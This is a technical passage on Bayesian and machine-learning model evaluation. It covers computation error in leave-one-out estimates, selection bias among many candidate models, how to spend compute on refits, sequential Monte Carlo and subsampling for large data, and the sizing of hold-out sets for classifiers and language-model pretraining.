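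The reply was that even a tiny difference gives a probability close to 1 if its standard error is small enough, and that the documentation advises caution when the output shows the 4-nat warning, as it did here.

The reply explains the arithmetic, but the probability deserves little trust. In the regression with a useless variable, a z near zero also makes the standard error much smaller than the actual error. The standard error also leaves out the randomness of the posterior draws, which can easily make two runs of the same model differ by 0.1 nats. It makes sense to look at the size of the difference first and ignore p_worse when the difference is below 4 nats.

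### When computation error matters

Pairing removes much of the sampling error but not the random part of the computation error, because each model normally has its own posterior draws. If each total has a random computation error of 1 nat, the difference has an error of about 1.4 nats. Adding this to the sampling error of 6.2 nats in the example with 200 observations gives

$$\sqrt{6.2^2+1.4^2}\approx 6.4 ,$$

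which hardly changes the conclusion. More generally, a random computation error one third as large as the standard error of the difference widens the total error by only about 5%.

Bias needs a stricter limit than random error because it shifts the estimated difference between the models instead of adding to the uncertainty around it. PSIS tends to overestimate predictive performance and refits tend to underestimate it, so using PSIS for one model and refits for the other can make the two biases add up in the difference. In the comparison of models for seizure counts, plain PSIS overstated one model's lead by more than four times the reported standard error, which did not reflect this bias.

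Whether the computation error matters therefore depends on its size relative to both the difference and its standard error. If one model leads by 40 nats with a standard error of 30, reducing a computation error from 2 nats to 0.2 wouldn't make the comparison any more conclusive. If the lead is 6 nats with a standard error of 2, the same improvement could matter. Vehtari and Bockting measured the error of one model's total, not that of a difference. Without measurements of the error in a difference, the cautious choice is to add the predicted biases of the two totals when their signs would push the difference in the same direction, and not to count on any cancellation.

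### Choosing among many models

The standard errors above describe two models chosen in advance. When an analyst picks the best of many, the winner is likely to be one whose error happened to be positive, so its score is too high on average. Suppose that every candidate predicts exactly as well as a baseline model, and that the estimated differences from the baseline have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 5 nats. The best candidate's apparent lead is then, on average:

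| Candidates | Average apparent lead of the best (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |

With 100 candidates, a typical winner is 2.5 standard errors ahead, which gives the baseline a p_worse of about 0.99. The lead also passes the 4-nat rule, and having more than 100 observations doesn't prevent this. Real candidates often share variables, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller than in the table. But the number of candidates can grow quickly, and choosing a subset from 20 variables means choosing among more than a million models.

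Vehtari considers the bias from picking the best-scoring model small when there are only a few models. The risk is somewhat lower with slow models, since few people fit a hundred versions of a model that takes days. It is greater when an approximation makes each score quick to compute, as when ALO scores hundreds of penalty settings from fast fits. More accurate leave-one-out scores don't help, because the bias comes from selecting on sampling error, which remains even when the scores are computed exactly.

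To measure the bias that selection introduces, nested cross-validation leaves out each outer fold in turn, repeats the entire selection on the remaining data, and scores the selected model on the fold left out. With ten outer folds and ten-fold cross-validation inside each, every candidate needs 100 fits, or 50 hours in the running example. This gives a fairer score for the selection procedure but doesn't make it choose a better model. Vehtari also points to a 2024 method by McLatchie and Vehtari that estimates the bias and corrects for it with much less computation.

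It is often better not to choose a single model. If a few models have similar scores, Sivula and colleagues recommend averaging their predictions, preferably by stacking, which chooses the weights that maximise the leave-one-out score of the combined prediction. To choose among many variables, they recommend projection predictive selection. The analyst fits one large model with sensible priors, then looks for a small set of variables that can reproduce its predictions. The smaller models are fitted to the large model's predictions instead of the noisy outcomes, so chance variation affects the search much less.

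## How should a fixed compute budget be spent?

More computing time can reduce computation error and training-size bias, but not sampling error. Once the first two are small compared with the sampling error, the time is better spent improving the model.

Vehtari and colleagues fitted 105 protein regressions with both normal and Student-t noise, and reported that one fit took about nine minutes on a desktop computer.

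| Computation | Time |
|---|---|
| Original fits | about 30 hours |
| PSIS for all models | under a minute |
| Refits for the 405 flagged observations | 42 hours |
| Ten-fold cross-validation (estimated) | about 5 days |
| Exact LOO (estimated) | 125 days |

The 405 refits took about 6.2 minutes each. At that speed, 5 days and 125 days would cover only one noise model per protein, so fitting both noise models would probably take about twice as long.

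Selective refitting saved time because PSIS flagged few observations in each model, on average 3.4 with normal noise and 0.5 with Student-t noise. The refits were necessary because some of the PSIS errors were large enough to distort the comparison between the noise models. After the refits, the Student-t model predicted much better for most proteins, and the normal model wasn't clearly better for any. Fitting only the Student-t models would have required 53 refits, which would have taken about five and a half hours.

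### What each method requires

The table below is for n observations, S posterior draws and p coefficients. It leaves out the fit to the full data.

| Method | Extra fits | Main memory use | What can run in parallel | Typical bias | Available warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 1 | one model | little | too pessimistic, from less training data | standard error only |
| K-fold | K | one model per machine | the K refits | too pessimistic, less so for larger K | convergence checks |
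| PSIS | 0 | S × n log-likelihoods | observations | too optimistic when it fails | k̂ and predicted error |
| Mixture sampling | about 1 | S × n log-likelihoods | chains, then observations | can be very optimistic if a few observations dominate | convergence checks, k̂ and predicted error |
| ALO | 0 | a p × p matrix | observations | small unless the curvature or active set changes | none as standard; a second Newton step helps |
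| Exact LOO | n | one model per machine | the n refits | almost none from training size; too low for outliers in Bayesian models | convergence checks and predicted error |

Kelter (2020) points out in *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* that exact LOO takes longer with more parameters, because each fit is slower, and with more observations, because there are more fits. If the time per fit is also proportional to the number of observations, ten times as much data makes exact LOO take 100 times as long, but ten-fold cross-validation only ten times as long.

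### Many short chains

An ordinary refit starts from scratch, although the posterior without one fold is usually close to the full posterior. Cooper and colleagues use this similarity to shorten the refits:

1. Fit the model to all the data and check it as usual.
2. For each fold, start several chains at random draws from the full posterior. Reuse the sampler's settings, such as its step size, and discard a very short warm-up.
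3. Run the chains for all folds together on a graphics processor, saving only what the scores and diagnostics require.
4. Check convergence across all folds.

Saving only the log scores matters because graphics processors have limited memory. With 1,000 folds, four chains per fold, 1,000 draws per chain and 300 parameters, the full set of draws takes up 9.6 gigabytes, while the log scores take up 32 megabytes.

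The chains also have to advance in sync. Stan's usual sampler varies the path length from step to step, so fast chains would have to wait for slow ones. Cooper and colleagues use a simpler sampler with a fixed path length and write their models for the JAX software library. An analyst with a working Stan model would therefore need to allow time to rewrite it.

Checking thousands of chains for convergence requires a different threshold. The usual statistic, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and approaches 1 as they converge. A common limit is 1.01, but with many folds the largest R̂ can easily exceed this by chance. To estimate how large it would typically be if the chains had mixed, Cooper and colleagues cut the chains into blocks, shuffle the blocks between chains, and recompute the largest R̂ many times. In their example with 50 groups, the chains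 failed this check after 50 iterations and passed after 100. The estimated difference between two models settled within a few hundred iterations, although the largest R̂ stayed above 1.01 for most of the 1,000.

They argue that short chains are enough for model comparison because the random error from the draws is usually much smaller than the sampling error. They are right about the random error, but refits also have a downward bias inversely proportional to the number of draws. For a total with a random computation error of 0.5 nats, the half-squared rule predicts a bias of about −0.13 nats. With a tenth as many draws, the random error rises to 1.6 nats and the bias to −1.25 nats. Short chains therefore still need the predicted-error check from Vehtari and Bockting.

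### Moving the draws in steps

Sequential Monte Carlo moves the existing draws to a new distribution through a series of intermediate ones. Han and Gelman (2025), in *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models*, apply it separately to each fold, always starting from the full posterior. To leave out group g, they gradually weaken its likelihood:

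$$p_a(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid y_{-g})\,p(y_g\mid\theta)^a .$$

The algorithm raises the likelihood of the held-out group g to a power a, which it lowers in steps from 1 (the full posterior) to 0 (the posterior without the group). Lowering the power from a to a′ gives each draw the weight p(y_g | θ)^(a′−a). The algorithm chooses a′ so that the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would give about the same precision, falls to half. It then resamples the draws in proportion to their weights and moves each one with a few MCMC steps. If PSIS can reweight the current draws to a = 0 with an acceptable k̂, the algorithm skips the remaining MCMC steps.

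In the earlier normal example with 24 measurements per person and τ = σ, removing a person in one step gives weights with a tail index of 0.96. For a person whose average equals the population mean, the halving rule splits the removal into six steps and lowers the tail index to at most 0.47 in each.

Han and Gelman tested the method on 919 radon measurements from 85 Minnesota counties, with 1 to 116 per county. One fit took 15 minutes, so refitting without each county in turn could take 21 hours. PSIS became less accurate for larger counties, while sequential Monte Carlo gave results close to those from refitting and took less time for every county. Many small counties needed no intermediate step.

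They also ran ten-fold cross-validation on sales of 209 products in ten shops, with products from every department in each fold. The ten refits took about 12 minutes each, or two hours altogether. Sequential Monte Carlo gave nearly identical scores in substantially less time. PSIS had relative errors of 5–10% in some folds.

The method's final estimate, like a refit's, averages the held-out likelihood over draws from the reduced posterior. Both can therefore be biased downward for large, influential groups, so agreement between them doesn't rule out the bias. An analyst could avoid this bias by computing the score from the whole path instead of only the last step, because the product of the intermediate weights' averages estimates 1/p(y_g | y_−g).

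### PSIS for very large data sets

PSIS usually takes little extra computation, but not when n is very large. With a million observations and 4,000 draws, it needs four billion log-likelihood values, which take up 32 gigabytes of memory. MCMC may also be too slow to produce the draws. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for large data* (Magnusson, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems.

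They replace MCMC with a fast approximation q to the posterior. This can be a Laplace approximation or the result of variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Each draw from q then gets the weight

$$r_s=\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta_s)}\times\frac{p(\theta_s\mid y)}{q(\theta_s)} .$$

The first factor removes observation i, as in ordinary PSIS, and the second corrects for the approximation. The second factor is the same for every observation, so a poor approximation can raise all the k̂ values.

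To avoid running PSIS for every observation, they compute a quick score c_i = log p(y_i | θ̂) for each one, using a single set of parameter values θ̂. They then sample m observations with replacement, giving observation i the probability π_i = c_i/Σc_j, and compute the PSIS score ℓ_i only for those. The estimated total and its added variance are

$$\widehat{\text{elpd}}=\frac1m\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i},\qquad
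\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\Big(\frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}-\widehat{\text{elpd}}\Big)^2 .$$

The variance of the estimate depends on how much the ratio of the PSIS score to the quick score varies across observations. If every PSIS score were 1.02 times the quick score, each ratio ℓ_i/π_i would equal the correct total, and a single observation would be enough. With a million observations, 1,000 draws and a sample of 500, the method takes about 1.5 million likelihood evaluations instead of a billion.

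In a simulated regression with 100 coefficients, subsampling added these standard errors to the total:

| Observations sampled | Sampling by quick score (nats) | Simple random sampling (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.6 | 2,198 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 599 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 213 |

The ordinary sampling error was 71 nats. Adding 13.6 nats of independent error raises this only to 72, so even ten observations seem to be enough to estimate the total. They are less reliable for estimating the sampling error itself. That estimate was 67 nats in this run but only 23 in another, where the sampling probabilities came from the full posterior instead of θ̂, so a larger sample is safer.

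Comparing models also requires a larger sample. Magnusson and colleagues used 12,573 radon measurements to compare a model in which only the intercept varies between counties with one in which the slope does too. With all the observations, the second model scored about 220 nats higher, with a standard error of 26. With samples of 500, the estimated difference was 208 nats, but subsampling alone added a standard error of about 66 nats if the two samples were independent.

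*Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Bayesian Model Comparison in Large Data* (2020) improves this with a difference estimator. It adds up the quick scores of all observations, then uses a simple random sample to estimate the correction:

$$\widehat{\text{elpd}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i+\frac nm\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(\ell_i-c_i).$$

The sampling probabilities no longer depend on the model, so all models can share one sample, and similar errors can cancel when the models are compared. The scores can also be positive, as they often are for densities. If 100,000 scores have a standard deviation of 1 nat and the corrections to the quick scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, a sample of 500 adds a standard error of about 89 nats to the total score, compared with about 4,460 without the quick scores. The standard error from having only 100,000 observations would be 316 nats.

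Neither estimator corrects a bad posterior approximation. For the radon model with varying slopes, one variational approximation gave a total 195 nats above the MCMC result. Its k̂ was 2.98, so an analyst would have known not to trust the approximation. But k̂ can be too strict. In a regression with correlated coefficients, k̂ flagged every observation even though the total was only 20 nats too low.

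### How large should a hold-out set be?

A hold-out set of h independent examples estimates a classifier's accuracy p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/h). At 90% accuracy, this is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 3 points for 100. The hold-out set only needs to be large enough to give the desired precision, so it can be a smaller share of a larger data set.

With a million examples, holding out 10,000 leaves 99% for training. If the reducible error is inversely proportional to the square root of the training size, training on 1% less data raises it by about 0.5%. Even if the entire 10% error rate is reducible, this adds only 0.05 percentage points, much less than the holdout estimate's standard error of 0.3 points.

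With 2,000 examples, holding out 400 gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Five-fold cross-validation also trains each network on 1,600 examples, so it has the same training-size bias. But it scores all 2,000 examples, which lowers the standard error to roughly 0.7 points. K-fold is therefore most useful when data are scarce.

Comparing two networks on the same examples takes less data, because only the examples that exactly one network gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If these are 5% of the total and the accuracies are close, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 2.2 with 100.

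### K-fold against hold-out for image classifiers

Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared five-fold cross-validation with holding out a fifth of the data for choosing training settings on small medical data sets. The tasks were to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and to separate benign skin lesions from malignant or premalignant ones. For each data set, Buturović used each method to choose among 50 combinations of settings for a network pretrained on general images. Buturović then retrained the network with the chosen settings on all the development data and tested it on at least 2,000 separate images.

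The outcome was the absolute gap between the winner's validation AUC and its test AUC. These are the reductions in that gap from using five-fold instead of a fixed hold-out set, for the ResNet-18 network:

| Development images | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

A second type of network gave similar results on the X-rays. The advantage at 100 images isn't surprising. A fifth of the X-rays contains only about five pneumonia cases and 15 others, so the hold-out AUC is computed from about 75 pairs of one pneumonia case and one other X-ray.

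K-fold improved the estimate of performance much more than it improved the final networks, which were seldom much better. With 100 X-rays, five-fold tuning raised ResNet-18's test AUC by 0.051, but with 1,000 or more images the methods never differed by more than 0.007.

In 11 of 12 medical comparisons, drawing a new random hold-out set for every combination worked worse than keeping one fixed set. A likely reason is that the combinations are then scored on different images, so the top-scoring one may have had an easy set.

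Buturović tried the same number of combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation as with hold-out, so five-fold used about five times as much computing time. The study therefore doesn't show how to spend a fixed budget. With the same number of fits, hold-out could have tried 250 combinations, which might have found better settings but would probably have made the winning score more optimistic.

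Five-fold cross-validation had no clear advantage on Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday images in 200 classes, with development sets of 2,000 to 10,000 images. Every method gave accurate validation scores. But the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, the source of these images, so the result may not apply to unfamiliar images.

### Seeds and related examples

When the hold-out set is large, the random seed can matter more than the choice of test examples. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the test set adds a standard error of 0.3 points. One run then estimates the training method's average accuracy with a total error of about 0.58 points, and the mean of five runs has an error of 0.37 points. If the goal is to evaluate the training method, five runs with different seeds on one split are a better use of time here than five folds. If the goal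 is to evaluate a network that has already been trained, testing that network is enough.

K-fold with a different seed for each fold also averages over seeds, but it mixes the effect of the seed with that of the training data. Buturović separated the two effects by running five seeds on each of five samples of images.

Adding seeds or folds does not help if related examples appear in both the training and test sets. The skin-lesion data contain several images of some lesions, so Buturović kept all images of a lesion together, and did the same with each patient's X-rays. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units when the aim is to predict for new people.

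Related examples also make the estimate less precise, even when the split keeps each person's examples together. With m examples per person and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m−1)ρ times as large as for independent examples. For 20 recordings per person and ρ = 0.3, that factor is 6.7. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for the 600 recordings is then 3.2 percentage points instead of 1.2.

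### Tuning inside folds and reusing the networks

If the held-out fold is also used to decide when to stop training, or to make any other choice, its score is no longer independent of that choice. One solution is to take a further validation set from the training part. Buturović instead tuned the number of passes through the data along with the other settings, so the final network could train on all the data without a validation set to decide when to stop.

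Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits for full nested cross-validation as

$$K_{\text{outer}}\,(K_{\text{inner}}\,M+1),$$

where M is the number of candidate settings. Five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidates need 505 fits. An inner hold-out set in place of the inner folds reduces this to 105. It makes the choice of settings noisier but still keeps the outer examples out of that choice.

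After K-fold cross-validation, one can also keep the K networks and average their predicted probabilities instead of training a final network. The log score of the averaged prediction is never lower than the mean of the networks' log scores. For example, if two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct answer, their log scores average −0.40, while the averaged probability of 0.7 has a log score of −0.36. The cross-validation score is therefore a conservative estimate of the ensemble's score, apart from sampling error and any optimistic bias from tuning.

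Evaluating the ensemble itself requires a separate test set, because every development example helped train K−1 of its members and scores on those examples would be too optimistic. Each prediction also takes K times as much computation as it would with a single model, which can soon exceed the computation saved by skipping one training run.

### A six-hour hierarchical model

Suppose a model of 2,000 measurements from 200 patients takes six hours to fit, and the analyst has three days on one machine. Exact LOO would take 500 days, and leaving out each patient in turn would take 50.

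The analyst should save the draws of all patient-specific and shared parameters from the first fit. PSIS can then estimate performance on new measurements from known patients, and integrated PSIS can do the same for new patients. If both pass their checks, the analyst can stop there.

If ordinary LOO fails, the suggested next step in the stepwise workflow is a balanced mixture, which takes about six more hours. If fewer than about ten observations are flagged, refitting without them is also reasonable. Otherwise, the analyst can use ten-fold cross-validation, which takes 60 hours, and still finish within three days after trying the mixture first. If the model will be used to predict for new patients, the folds have to be grouped by patient.

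Ten-fold cross-validation for two models would take 120 hours, which is too long. Starting the chains from the full posterior, with 100 warm-up steps and 500 further steps instead of Stan's usual 1,000 of each, would reduce this to about 36 hours if all steps take equally long. Each refit would have half as many draws, which would probably about double the bias. The analyst could first check whether one model already leads by far more than the likely computation error, since the refits would then not change which model comes out ahead.

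### A network fine-tuned on 2,000 examples

Suppose one training run takes ten minutes, there are ten candidate settings, and 12 hours are available, enough for 72 runs. Full nested cross-validation with five inner folds would need 255 runs, or more than 42 hours.

Five outer folds with an inner hold-out set need only 55 training runs. In each outer fold, the analyst sets aside 400 examples, tries the ten settings on a single split of the other 1,600, retrains with the best setting on all 1,600, and tests the network on the 400. Repeating the search on all 2,000 examples and training the final network takes 11 more runs, for a total of 66 runs, or 11 hours.

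At 90% accuracy, the final estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Each inner hold-out set has 320 examples, which gives its accuracy estimate a standard error of 1.7 points, so the search may not find the best setting. Buturović's results suggest that missing it often makes little difference to the final network. If the examples come from patients, both the inner and outer splits have to keep each patient's examples together.

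If the settings are fixed in advance, plain five-fold cross-validation takes only 50 minutes. The analyst could then repeat it with several seeds or fold assignments to see how much the result depends on them.

### A large pretraining run

For a language model that takes 30 days to train, five-fold cross-validation would take five more runs on 80% of the data, or about 120 extra days of computing. A single held-out set is the obvious choice. If the average loss per token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across documents, 10,000 independent documents give the mean over documents a standard error of 0.005 nats. At 1,000 tokens each, these documents would be a millionth of a ten-trillion-token training set.

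Near-copies of the same text are a bigger risk than a small hold-out set. The developers should remove copies of the held-out documents from the training data and keep related pages on one side of the split. If the model has to handle future text, some of the held-out documents should be newer than all the training data.

If training uses each document only once, every new batch is a small hold-out set until the model updates on it. The loss before each update therefore tracks performance on unseen text without extra computation, again provided that the batch contains no copies of earlier documents. A separate hold-out set is still useful because it lets developers compare different stages of training on the same text.

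The remaining budget is better spent choosing settings before the long run starts. Smaller trial runs can compare several settings with several seeds each, although the ranking may change at full size. If these runs all use the same hold-out set, the final model needs a fresh one, since the best of many trial scores is partly due to luck. Influence estimates might help the developers trace which documents affected a particular output, but they are too unreliable to replace the hold-out loss.
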